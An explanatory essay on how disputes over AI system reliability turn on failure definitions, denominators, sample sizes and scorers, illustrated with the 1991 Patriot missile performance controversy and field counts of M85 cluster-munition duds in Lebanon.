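# Disputes over whether an AI system is reliable when there is no agreed test

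## What a reliability claim says and what a test protocol settles

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its task requires, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. Makers, buyers, regulators and critics of artificial intelligence (AI) usually argue about it without an agreed test. They dispute how often a legal research tool invents a court case, how often a police facial recognition system identifies the wrong person, and whether the software in a weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian. One side may cite a much higher failure rate than the other, and both figures can be arithmetically correct because the two sides counted different events or divided by different totals.

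Armies, arms-control negotiators and aviation authorities faced disputes like these long before language models existed. In missile defence, cluster munitions, nuclear testing and aircraft certification, people argued over what to count and who could see the results. Many of those disputes are old enough that we know how they turned out, while most of the ones about AI are still going on. The comparison is imperfect because AI systems, unlike artillery shells, can be updated every few weeks, but the problems of counting are almost the same.

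### Reliability, accuracy, capability and safety

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, uses nearly the same definition. The *reliability* entry (2015) in Electropedia, the commission's online vocabulary, defines it as the "probability of performing as required" over a time interval and under given conditions. Its notes list the mode of operation, stress, environment and maintenance among those conditions.

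Hours are the natural unit for a pump, but uses are easier to count for an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools. If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Under that assumption, an agent that succeeds on 99% of its tasks has about a 37% chance of finishing 100 in a row without a failure.

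The definition leaves open whose requirement counts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey written with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, but developers and users can intend different things. For a pump or a brake, laws, standards and contracts usually settle the requirement. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) points out that AI has no standard performance metric to settle it, so evaluators often use a benchmark instead, which is a set of test tasks or questions.

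A benchmark score is normally an average accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes accuracy from reliability, and its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values, or to values accepted as true. Suppose two agents are both 90% accurate. If one fails on the same identifiable tenth of its tasks every time, its owner can give those tasks to people, but if the other fails on a different tenth in each run, its owner has to check everything. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this argument against single-run scores, and NIST's own data contain a mild example. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its statistical work on AI tests, describes models that averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about logical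 validity. A model tended to get the same table problem right or wrong each time, while its answers to the same logic question varied more.

Capability is what a system can do when the conditions suit it, so testers measure it by adjusting their prompts until the model performs at its best. That procedure is wrong for a reliability test, which should measure how the model performs in ordinary use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide agent reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They treat all four as independent of raw capability, so a less capable system can be more reliable than a more capable one within a narrow range of work.

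Safety, in the broader sense that NIST uses, concerns danger to life, health, property or the environment. An agent that refuses half its tasks is unreliable but may be safe. The reverse case, a system that is reliable but unsafe, is harder to judge. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in a military ethics journal, discusses missiles that home in on the strongest radio source in front of them and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. The article considers such a missile reliable even when it strikes a civilian transmitter, since it did what its design predicts and the fault lies with whoever fired it there. That verdict depends on the requirement, because the same missile has failed if it was required to strike only military transmitters.

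### One record, four failure rates

A sentence such as "the system is 99% reliable" has a definite meaning only once somebody has fixed six things:

- the failure definition, the rule that says which outcomes count as failures;
- the denominator, the total that the failures are divided by;
- the operating conditions, meaning the environment, users and inputs for which the claim should hold;
- the sample size;
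- the scorer, the person or program that marks each outcome;
- the ground truth, the record of what really happened or what the right answer was.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks. It gets 900 right, refuses 60 and gets 40 wrong, and 5 of the 40 wrong results cost someone a lot of money. Changing only the definition of failure and the denominator can produce four different failure rates.

| What counts as a failure | Denominator | Failures | Failure rate |
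|---|---|---|---|
| Any task not done correctly | All 1,000 tasks | 100 | 10% |
| A wrong result | All 1,000 tasks | 40 | 4% |
| A wrong result | The 940 tasks answered | 40 | 4.3% |
| A costly wrong result | All 1,000 tasks | 5 | 0.5% |

The highest rate is twenty times the lowest, though nobody has falsified any data. A customer who needed the work done will care about the 10%, and an insurer will care about the 0.5%. The gap between 4% and 4.3% is small, but it widens as refusals become more common. If an agent refused 600 of the 1,000 tasks and still got 40 wrong, its error rate over all tasks would still be 4%, but one in ten of its answers would be wrong.

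Operating conditions can change the rate as much as the way it is calculated does. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* uses the example of a rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory, jams more often in a forest and more often still in a swamp or a sandy desert. The user matters too, since a trained marine will clear out the sand. The article concludes that we should ask only whether a weapon is reliable for a given task and user, not whether it is reliable in general. That goes a little too far, because an army can quote an average over a mix of terrains and soldiers, provided that it states the mix and the next war involves a similar one.

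AI benchmarks have the same weakness, but it is harder to see. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. In NIST's analysis, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For those pairs, a buyer who treats benchmark accuracy as generalized accuracy would conclude, without enough evidence, that one model is better across the wider population of questions.

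Scorers and ground truth should be disputed more than they are. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench and found errors in its grading. An agent that solved a task could lose marks because the answer key was wrong, and if it had been confident in its answer, it would also look overconfident. Princeton University's comment reports that predictability scores improved for almost every agent when the team kept only tasks with verified answers. Outside the laboratory, there may be no answer key. Flehmig and colleagues name the absence of ground-truth labels as one reason why monitoring methods that worked on curated test sets failed in real operation. In the example above, somebody had to check 940 answers to find the 40 wrong results, and without that check the only count would have been the number of complaints.

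### What a protocol fixes in advance

A test protocol is a written procedure that fixes the conditions, sample, scoring and reporting before the test begins. The timing matters because anyone who can choose the failure definition after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the 0.5% in the table, and an opponent can pick the one that gives the 10%.

Guidance on test protocols for AI is recent. In January 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". By July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, had published advice for outside evaluators. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises them to define what they are measuring before they run anything, then to write down which items the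 test includes and how they format the prompts, query the model and score its output. If a program, often another language model, grades the output, they should check its grades against human judgement on a representative sample. The document allows evaluators to revise prompts and scoring rules along the way if they record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This is sensible for exploratory work, but it leaves a loophole when a claim is disputed, because a developer could record ten honest revisions that all happen to help the model.

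*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act on networks, has a stricter plan. Its designers made the main outcome a yes-or-no question, whether the agent caused damage, and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They also based the number of runs on the claim they hoped to make, that the damage rate is below 1%.

A protocol of this kind determines what number a given set of events will produce, but people can still disagree about whether that number is good enough and whether damage was the right thing to count.

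### What a clean record proves

Developers often report that a test found no failures at all. How much that proves depends on the number of trials, and the calculation is short. With a failure probability of p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, as above. Set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate. A system with a failure rate of 3/n or worse would produce a record this clean at most about one time in twenty. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n.

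To claim with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below p, a test needs ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) trials, rounded up, without a failure. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses this formula as a stopping rule. For a rate below 1%, the formula gives 298.07, so the test needs 299 trials. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. Testing against the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without such a failure.

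Medicine has used the approximation for decades under the name "rule of three". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking two questions whenever a trial reports no harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed for how long. The formula deals only with numbers and doesn't account for how thoroughly anyone looked, so a scorer who misses half the failures will easily produce clean records.

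The rule can also reject good systems. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A tester can improve those odds by allowing one failure and raising the number of trials to 473, as long as they decide this before the test. In the worked example, the vendor's preferred figure of 5 costly errors in 1,000 tasks gives a measured rate of 0.5%, but it does not quite support the claim "below 1%" because the upper 95% bound is just over 1%.

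All of this assumes that n was fixed in advance, that the trials are independent and that future tasks resemble the test tasks. Running one easy task 300 times therefore doesn't count as 300 trials of the job. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which applies this rule to customer conversations, notes that the rule is only approximate if someone checks after every conversation and stops when the record looks good, and that the count must restart when the mix of tasks changes.

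The unit of the claim can change the answer more than any of this. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous multi-step task, where a clean record means the agent never completed a step. They took a four-step task with ten failed attempts at each step and asked how many attempts in real use this record covers if the chance of completing the whole task must stay at or below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The same forty test results cover up to 169 attempts by their formula if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

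### Three kinds of dispute

Some disputes are about what counts as a failure. If a hospital counts the 60 refusals as failures and the vendor does not, another 10,000 trials will not resolve their disagreement. They need to agree on a requirement, or at least publish both failure rates.

Other disputes are about what the data show. The parties agree on what counts as a failure but disagree about whether the sample was large enough, whether the test conditions resembled real use, or whether the scorer marked the results correctly. More trials and better statistics can narrow these disagreements and sometimes end them.

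A dispute over access is about who may see the system, its logs, its test data or the test itself. The White House said on August 3, 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced AI models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported the next day that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date on which companies would start using the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether there is anything in it to disagree with. But some secrecy improves a test. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes a government service that grades models on exclusive data. Withholding such data from developers protects the result, because a model trained on the questions may score higher than it would on unseen ones. Withholding the method and scoring rules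 from everyone else has no such benefit and makes the result harder to check.

Real disputes tend to mix these kinds. If a company withholds its logs, its critics have only the few failures that became public as evidence. The company can then correctly object that those failures don't establish a failure rate, because the critics don't know how many times the system was used.

### Who has to prove it

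When there is little evidence, the outcome of a dispute depends on the burden of proof, the rule for who must supply evidence and who prevails if there is none. Suppose a buyer requires a failure rate below 1% and the system has completed 50 trials without a failure. The upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is 5.8%, so the critic is right that nobody has shown it meets the requirement, though the vendor is also right that nobody has seen it fail. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% would complete 50 trials without a failure about 60% of the time, so this record barely helps distinguish a system that meets the requirement from one that narrowly misses it.

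In aviation, the burden of proof lies with the maker, who must show that aircraft systems meet reliability targets before they enter service. Researchers at Princeton University would like AI evaluation to move towards a similar approach, in which reliability thresholds inform deployment decisions. AI companies have occasionally taken on this burden themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. There is no such rule for most everyday uses of AI, and a product goes on sale unless somebody shows that it fails.

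Putting the burden on the maker has a drawback. Once a drug is on sale, doctors may report a side effect that never appeared in its trials. Regulatory guidance favours using the rule of three to estimate how often such an effect occurs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this estimate can be higher than the true frequency, even though nobody observed the effect in the trials. A small trial therefore makes a harmless drug look worse than a large trial would. The maker can correct this by testing more, but that may not be feasible for a missile that costs millions and meets its real operating conditions only in war.

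## The Patriot missile in the 1991 Gulf War

In January 1991, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the US Army's Patriot became the first defence used against ballistic missiles in combat. The Army reported an almost perfect success rate, then lowered it in stages to 59%. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued from television footage that the true rate was close to zero. The two sides never settled the matter. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) reviewed the dispute in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*. They had served on a panel that the American Physical Society set up in 1993, and they worked without access to the Army's classified studies.

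### Hitting a Scud

Patriot began as an anti-aircraft missile. The Army later changed its software so it could track ballistic missiles, then gave it a faster fuse and a warhead with heavier fragments. A radar on the ground followed both the Scud and the interceptor, and a computer steered the interceptor up the Scud's path so the two met almost head on. The interceptor carried 45 kg of metal pellets packed with explosive, and its own small radar set off the charge when the Scud was close, so it did not need a direct hit.

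The Patriot warhead's pellets were lethal only within about 5 to 10 metres. *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (Postol, 1992) compares the warhead to a shotgun. The pellets spread out, so a miss of 30 metres is one-ninth as likely to do damage as a miss of 10. An interceptor that found no target in the expected time blew itself up as a safety measure, which looked much like a hit to someone watching from a hotel roof.

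The Iraqi Scud was a difficult target, partly because it was badly made. To double the range to about 600 km, Iraqi engineers had cut the warhead from roughly 1,000 kg to 300 kg and lengthened the fuel tanks. The modified missiles therefore re-entered the atmosphere faster than the Soviet original, with their centre of gravity too far back to keep them stable, and most broke up. Patriot then faced a small warhead followed by a stream of tank and body fragments. It had passed its pre-war tests against missiles, but its designers had prepared it for slower ones. *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, the House Committee on Government Operations' report on its 1992 investigation, estimates that at least 45% of the 158 Patriots fired went after debris or false targets.

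Wartime statements blurred several events together. An intercept attempt was one interceptor going after one Scud. The Pentagon called all the attempts against one Scud an engagement, whether or not any of them worked. In April 1992, the Army used "intercept" to mean a hit, even if the warhead survived, while a warhead kill was a hit that destroyed the warhead.

About 80 Scuds came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the usual estimate is that Patriot engaged 44 of them, 16 over Israel and 28 over Saudi Arabia. One of the 44 was a Scud that Patriot never fired at. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), explains that a battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and a software error that grew with time made it look for the Scud in the wrong place. The Scud killed 28 Americans in a barracks. The Army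 counted this as a failed engagement, which was fair to the victims but contradicted its own definition of the term.

### From 96% to 59%

General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, once put Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, according to TIME's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*. The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* reports that President Bush announced 41 intercepts in 42 engagements during a visit to the factory of Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, on February 15, 1991. On March 13, after the war, an Army official told Congress that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, or 96%.

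In May 1991 the Army's figures were 80% for Saudi Arabia and 50% for Israel. Weighted by the number of engagements in each country, they give

(0.80 × 28 + 0.50 × 16) / 44 ≈ 69%

In April 1992 the Army lowered the two figures to 70% and 40%, for a combined success rate of 59%, or 26 successes and 18 failures. The war had ended before the first of these cuts, so all of them came from reassessing the same events.

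The scoring rules left a lot of room for this. Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, a review for Congress, lists three outcomes:

- a warhead kill, in which Patriot made the warhead explode, burn or fail to go off;
- a mission kill, in which Patriot diverted the Scud and it did no significant damage in the defended area;
- no kill, in which a powerful explosion on the ground caused significant damage.

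The scoring had no category for "we don't know", although the Army's revised study did score two engagements as unknown. In most cases the scorers relied on reports of damage on the ground. If there were none, they took this as proof that Patriot had destroyed the warhead. That is reasonable for a suburb of Tel Aviv, where people would almost certainly notice a quarter of a tonne of explosive going off, but many of the Scuds that the Army claimed as kills had come down in the desert, in the sea or in thinly populated country. The House committee also found that some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged were duds or burned only partly. The Army would have counted the same wreckage as evidence of a kill if a Patriot had been nearby.

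Few people had looked for damage in Saudi Arabia. The Army relied on a draft report by its Ballistic Research Laboratory. According to *Operation Desert Storm*, testimony on behalf of GAO (Davis 1992), the laboratory had one engineer in the country for 24 days, and he covered about a third of the engagements there. He reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when people had often filled in the crater and removed the debris. One photograph, supposedly of a warhead that Patriot had disabled, showed a fuel tank.

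The Army's other main source was a spreadsheet that an officer had compiled from telephone calls to keep colleagues informed. In several places, the operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The officer told the auditors he had never meant the spreadsheet as an analysis. When Hildreth compared the Army's claims with the supporting files, he found only one kill with credible data at every step from launch to impact.

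The House committee reports that nine officials from the Patriot office and related Army offices scored the missile's performance together with Raytheon staff, and that the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for analysis by April 1992. The engineers who built Patriot knew best how to read its data, but their employer and the programme office had the most to lose from a low score. This conflict of interest matters even if everyone acted in good faith. Hildreth noticed that when sources conflicted, the Army tended to choose the one that allowed it to presume a kill.

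By April 1992 the Army had dropped the spreadsheet and begun to grade its scores as high, medium or low confidence. It had high confidence in warhead kills for only 25% of the engaged Scuds, or about 11. The deputy project manager told GAO that "high" meant only that the scorers trusted those results more than the others. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), published that September, found strong evidence of warhead kills for 9%, or about 4 Scuds. Strong evidence meant, for example, a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or holes in it, or a radar track showing a sudden slowdown and debris after the explosion. The evidence for the other 16% was weaker, such as computer data showing that a Patriot had come near its target. The Patriot office's chief engineer admitted that the fuse could go off at six times the distance needed for a kill and the system would still record a kill.

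The 9% is the share of engagements with good evidence of success. People often quote it as Patriot's success rate, but the true rate could be higher or lower. In one place, a summary of the report refers to 9% of Patriot launches instead of engagements, which would be 14 of the 158 missiles fired.

### Craters in Israel and news film

In an article published in the winter of 1991–92, Postol first compared damage on the ground in Israel before and after Patriot arrived, and found more damage afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but a defence that stopped 96% of Scuds should have caused a large and obvious fall in damage. His argument was strong against the 96% figure but much weaker against later ones. Lewis and Postol (2000) acknowledge, in an article also called *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, that Postol revised his view of what the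 damage data could test after the Army raised its estimate of Patriot's failure rate about tenfold.

Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, drew the opposite conclusion from the damage. He told the House committee that more than 30 Scuds had fallen in the inhabited areas of each country without causing the catastrophic destruction expected from so much explosive, and that something must therefore have been stopping them. This is a fair point about Tel Aviv, but a warhead that was a dud from the start would also have caused less damage, just like one that Patriot had disabled.

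Israel had better records of where the missiles fell, because its teams went out after every attack. Its government has not published its studies, but the defence analyst Reuven Pedatzur testified in 1992 that Israeli officers credited Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps damaging two more. Moshe Arens, defence minister during the war, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The two armies' figures differed partly because they defined failure differently. Davis reports that an Israeli assessment counted any explosion on the ground as a failure, whereas the US Army ignored damage from falling fuel tanks. But these definitions cannot explain the whole difference between one Scud destroyed and the roughly six implied by the US Army's figure of 40%.

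Postol and his MIT colleague George Lewis then turned to footage from news crews. Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, worked out how to measure a miss with a camera whose settings they did not know. News cameras took 30 frames a second. A Scud high in the atmosphere fell at about 2 km per second, so from one frame to the next it moved up to 70 metres. They used this jump as their ruler. In the first frame that showed a Patriot exploding, they measured the distance on the screen between the Scud and the centre of the fireball and divided it by the jump to get a number, N. The explosion had happened at some unknown moment since the previous frame, and in that time the Scud could have moved by at most one jump. So

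true miss distance ≥ (N − 1) × apparent jump

A flat picture can make a distance look shorter than it is but never longer, so the bound holds for any camera angle. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a "clear miss" only when N was 3 or more. For a Scud filmed from the side at high altitude, that means the explosion was at least 140 metres from the target, which the pellets could destroy only from within 10 metres.

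Lewis and Postol found 24 clear misses in 32 intercept attempts. In the other 8, the Patriot's fireball covered the Scud, so they looked at what came out of the fireball instead of estimating a distance. Postol's testimony describes one such case over Riyadh. The first Patriot exploded hundreds of metres behind the Scud, which then broke apart. The second exploded beside what was probably a piece of fuel tank, and its fireball was large enough to hide the warhead. The warhead reappeared a tenth of a second later, and about 11 seconds after that there was a flash on the ground.

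They also counted Scuds for which they had only partial evidence, such as a ground flash or known damage. This brought the total to 29 engagements, with 28 failures, no warhead kills, and one Scud that may have landed outside the defended area. The Army's 59% success rate allows only 18 failures in all 44 engagements, so the two counts cannot both be right, even if Patriot succeeded in every engagement that the cameras missed.

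In April 1992, when he had evidence of 25 misses and one hit, Postol also made a statistical argument. If Patriot stopped 80% of Scuds by firing three interceptors at each, every interceptor must have had about a 42% chance of a hit, and the odds against such a poor sample were more than 60,000 to 1. For a success rate of 40%, the odds fall to 17 to 1. I would not rely on either figure, because the calculation assumes that the three interceptors' chances of a hit were independent, which is false if the same debris confused all of them.

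### The objections to the film

GAO consulted experts in universities, industry and government, who rejected this use of the footage. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) lists their reasons. News film has no depth and poor image quality, a single camera cannot fix a distance, and broadcasters may have spliced different engagements together. Test ranges, by contrast, use cameras that take 120 to 250 frames a second. GAO itself made no technical review of the tapes. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who testified at the same hearing as Postol, added that a successful kill would nearly always look like a miss, since the Scud would have flown past the fireball by the next frame.

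Sullivan and colleagues reviewed nine such objections and found them largely unconvincing. Several were true but irrelevant. The film cannot show whether a Patriot missed by 5 metres or 50, but it can show much larger misses. A real kill usually would show the fireball behind the Scud, but by one jump at most, and the clear misses were at least three jumps away.

Critics also suggested that the bright object leading the debris was not the warhead. The panel tested this by comparing falling times. From about 11 km up, a warhead reaches the ground in around 10 seconds and an empty fuel tank in 25 to 50, and the objects on film fell like warheads. The panel could not fully explain why they glowed, and one member, O'Dean Judd, had some remaining doubts about the identification but supported the overall conclusions. The panel had not measured the tapes itself, so its endorsement of the method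 does not extend to each reading.

Robert Stein and Kantelis, an engineer, both of Raytheon, and Zimmerman argue in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999) that the MIT criteria "virtually guarantee" failure. A few pellets might pierce a warhead and wreck its fuse without changing its path. The warhead would then look the same as it left the fireball, hit the ground at great speed and produce a flash. By the MIT criteria, that success would count as a failure. They sorted the 29 engagements by the best evidence against Patriot in each.

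| Best evidence of failure | Engagements | Stein and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive damage on the ground | 8 | Failures |
| Only clear misses on film | 4 | Disputed in two cases |
| Object left the fireball on the same path | 3 | Proves nothing |
| Flash on the ground | 12 | Proves nothing |
| Other reasons | 2 | Unsupported |

The objection is a good one for the three engagements in the middle row, which Lewis and Postol scored as failures because they saw no sign of a kill, much as the Army had scored kills because it saw no sign of damage. But the flashes matter far more. Without them and the weaker categories, 12 failures remain, and the Army's total of 18 kills is possible. If the flashes are exploding warheads, they and the damage cases alone make 19 certain failures, not counting the Scud that may have been outside the defended area. The Army's total is then impossible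 unless one of its claimed diversions is among those 19.

Stein and colleagues point out that a heavy object can flash on impact without exploding, as tests of a non-explosive anti-tank missile showed. The energy figures in the panel's article weaken this argument. A whole Scud striking the ground releases about 2,700 million joules, more than the 1,100 million in its explosive, but a warhead that has broken away from its missile releases only 74 million. Most Scuds broke up, and no film shows an intact one landing. Six of the 18 flashes on film also coincide with extensive damage. I think most of the flashes were explosions and the 59% figure is wrong.

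Stein and colleagues also say that in two of the clear misses, searchers recovered Scud debris that had holes made by Patriot fragments or had pieces of Patriot embedded in it. Lewis and Postol reply that the debris, as described, does not show that Patriot destroyed the warheads. The evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot judge who is right.

### The missing recordings

Many air-defence radars record all the data they collect, but Patriot units in the Gulf normally ran without recorders, apparently because the Army feared that the devices would cause malfunctions. Operators could print a snapshot of the radar data by pressing a button, but they were unlikely to think of this during an attack. Israel insisted on portable recorders towards the end of the war, and these captured three engagements, but there were no such recorders in Saudi Arabia.

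The Army kept its scores for individual engagements secret, so Sullivan and colleagues could compare only totals. They asked the Army to release at least the score and confidence grade for each Scud. In March 1994, the American Physical Society offered to study the film and the classified data together. The Defense Department declined two months later, saying that another independent review would add little to what it already understood.

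Releasing the scores would still help, because anyone could then compare the Army's verdict on each Scud with the film, but it would not recover the radar tracks. For the 15 or so engagements that Lewis and Postol could not score, the only evidence is some printouts, the crews' memories and reports on craters that people had often filled in. GAO's four strongest cases may be among these engagements. The film can show that Patriot did much worse than the Army said, but nobody can now establish whether it destroyed no warheads or a handful, because nobody recorded what happened while it could still be measured.

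By the 2003 war with Iraq, the Army had fitted Patriot with data recorders. In Government Executive's *Army claims perfect missile interception record in Iraq war* (2003), Brigadier General John Urias credits the change to lessons from the 1991 war. The Army said that Patriot had successfully engaged nine Iraqi missiles, meaning that Patriot had attacked them and none had caused damage. This time, senior officials warned that conclusions about actual intercepts would have to wait for the radar data.

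## Cluster munitions and the one per cent failure rate

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosive charges, known as bomblets or submunitions. Some land without exploding, and these duds can kill people long after the fighting ends. In April 2007 one killed a woman working in her garden in the Lebanese village of Aynata. Duds stay where they fall, so people can count these failures more easily than those of Patriot missiles, which left little to study when they missed their targets.

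In 2007 more than 90 governments were negotiating a ban on cluster munitions. Several states and manufacturers wanted to exempt bomblets that had a self-destruct fuze or failed less than 1% of the time. Their model case was the M85, which Israel Military Industries (IMI) had designed and most experts considered the best available. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a report by a bomb-disposal company, Norway's defence research institute and the aid group Norwegian People's Aid, compared the weapon's test results with what it had left on the ground in Lebanon. It found failure rates of around 10%.

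### How the fuze works

An M85 weighs 292 grams, and the Israeli artillery shells in the study each carried 49 of them. A timer opens the shell 400 to 600 metres above the ground, and a small charge pushes the bomblets out of the back. Then the following has to happen:

1. The spin that the bomblet inherits from the shell forces a locking pin out of the fuze.
2. A ribbon unfurls, and its drag unscrews the striker.
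3. The spin moves a slide across the fuze and brings the detonator under the striker, which arms the bomblet.
4. A small hammer on the slide lights a slow-burning delay.
5. When the bomblet lands, the striker hits the detonator and sets off the main charge.
6. If that fails, the delay should fire the detonator 15 seconds after it was lit, usually 5 to 7 seconds after landing.

The last step, the self-destruct mechanism, helps only if the bomblet has armed. It uses the same detonator as the impact fuze, so a torn ribbon or a jammed slide disables both. King and colleagues counted at least 20 things that could go wrong before either fuze was ready to work.

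### The case for a threshold

IMI developed the M85 because older American bomblets left so many duds. Israel fired about four million bomblets of all types into southern Lebanon in 2006, most of them American, and the local mine-clearance centre thought 25% was a realistic failure rate. That rate would mean about a million duds, compared with 400,000 at 10% and 40,000 at 1%. A rule that pushed armies towards better fuzes could have prevented a great deal of harm, even if the fuzes failed more often than advertised. Such a rule was also practical, because a manufacturer can test a shell before selling it.

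Britain proposed banning only bomblets without a fail-safe mechanism. Its army had fired 102,802 M85 bomblets in Iraq in 2003, and its commanders had assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. Norway had adopted a national failure limit of 1% in 2004 and promised to apply it whatever the weather or terrain.

Opponents of a ban also stress that these weapons are useful and can be used lawfully. The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* argues for an agreement on designs that reduce unintended harm, which it says all weapons of war can cause. But even a low failure rate can leave many duds, because each cluster munition carries so many bomblets. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* (2025) compares two versions of the American ATACMS missile at a hypothetical failure rate of 10%. An attack with 500 missiles would leave 50 duds if each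 carried a single warhead, and 47,500 if each carried 950 bomblets.

### Counting duds in Lebanon

Israel had not said where it had fired M85s or how many, so King and colleagues had to use debris to estimate the number fired, which is the denominator of the failure rate. Each shell drops its base near the bomblets, and the empty casing flies on and makes a crater. The researchers counted these parts to estimate how many shells had opened over a site, then multiplied by 49, the number of bomblets in each shell. A clearance team searched the surface and then the soil to a depth of 20 cm, and continued until it was 50 metres beyond the last find.

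Clearance records listed 107 places where Israel had used either the M85 or a very similar bomblet without a self-destruct fuze. The researchers confirmed 19 of them as M85 sites and studied six in detail. Three had enough evidence to calculate a failure rate.

| Site | Shells | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | 4 | 196 | 19 | 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
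| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Altogether this makes 42 duds from 392 bomblets. A failure rate of 1% would have produced about four.

The counting rules lowered the reported failure rate. At CBU 804, the debris suggested three shells, but the researchers assumed four because they could not exclude a fourth. With three, the rate would have been 12.9%. They also left out three duds that the Lebanese army said it had cleared, because nobody could confirm where they had been. At CBU 601 Alpha, three more shells had opened too low or hit the ground unopened, leaving 43 duds among their 147 bomblets. King and colleagues excluded these shells because they wanted to measure how often the bomblets failed, not the shells. For people farming the land, the relevant failure rate includes those shells, which brings the rate for the site to 25%.

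At the other three sites, the researchers could not establish how many shells had fallen, so they worked backwards from the number of duds. One site had about 20 duds in a square 50 metres across. If the failure rate were 1%, Israel would have had to hit that spot with about 40 shells, and there was no sign of such a bombardment.

The survey included only sites where somebody had found duds, a selection problem the researchers acknowledge. If the true failure rate were 1%, about six shells in ten would leave no duds, and nobody would report them. The average for Lebanon could therefore be lower than 10%, and King and colleagues do not present 10% as an average. At another M85 site, the clearance organisation Mines Advisory Group estimated a failure rate of only 1.5% to 3% after a brief visit, but it expected a full search to find more duds.

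However, selection can't reconcile the 1% claim with the number of duds at CBU 805. If each bomblet had an independent 1% chance of failing, the probability that three shells would leave 17 or more duds would be less than one in a billion, which is too low to expect even at the worst site in the country. A defective batch could produce a cluster of failures, but the rates were similar at three separate sites.

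The Norwegian foreign ministry paid for the study while Norway was leading the campaign for a treaty, and Norwegian People's Aid supported a ban. But the researchers photographed the duds and published their calculations for each site, so a sceptic can check their counts. The US Army never let anyone check its Patriot scores this way.

### Why the tests looked better

Norway's M85s had failed 2.04% of the time in earlier tests, and British ones 2.3% of the time at the same range in 2005. When the press reported this, the defence minister ordered a larger trial. In 2006, at Hjerkinn in the Norwegian mountains, the army fired 192 shells containing 9,408 M85s. Of the M85s, 104 failed to explode, a failure rate of 1.11%.

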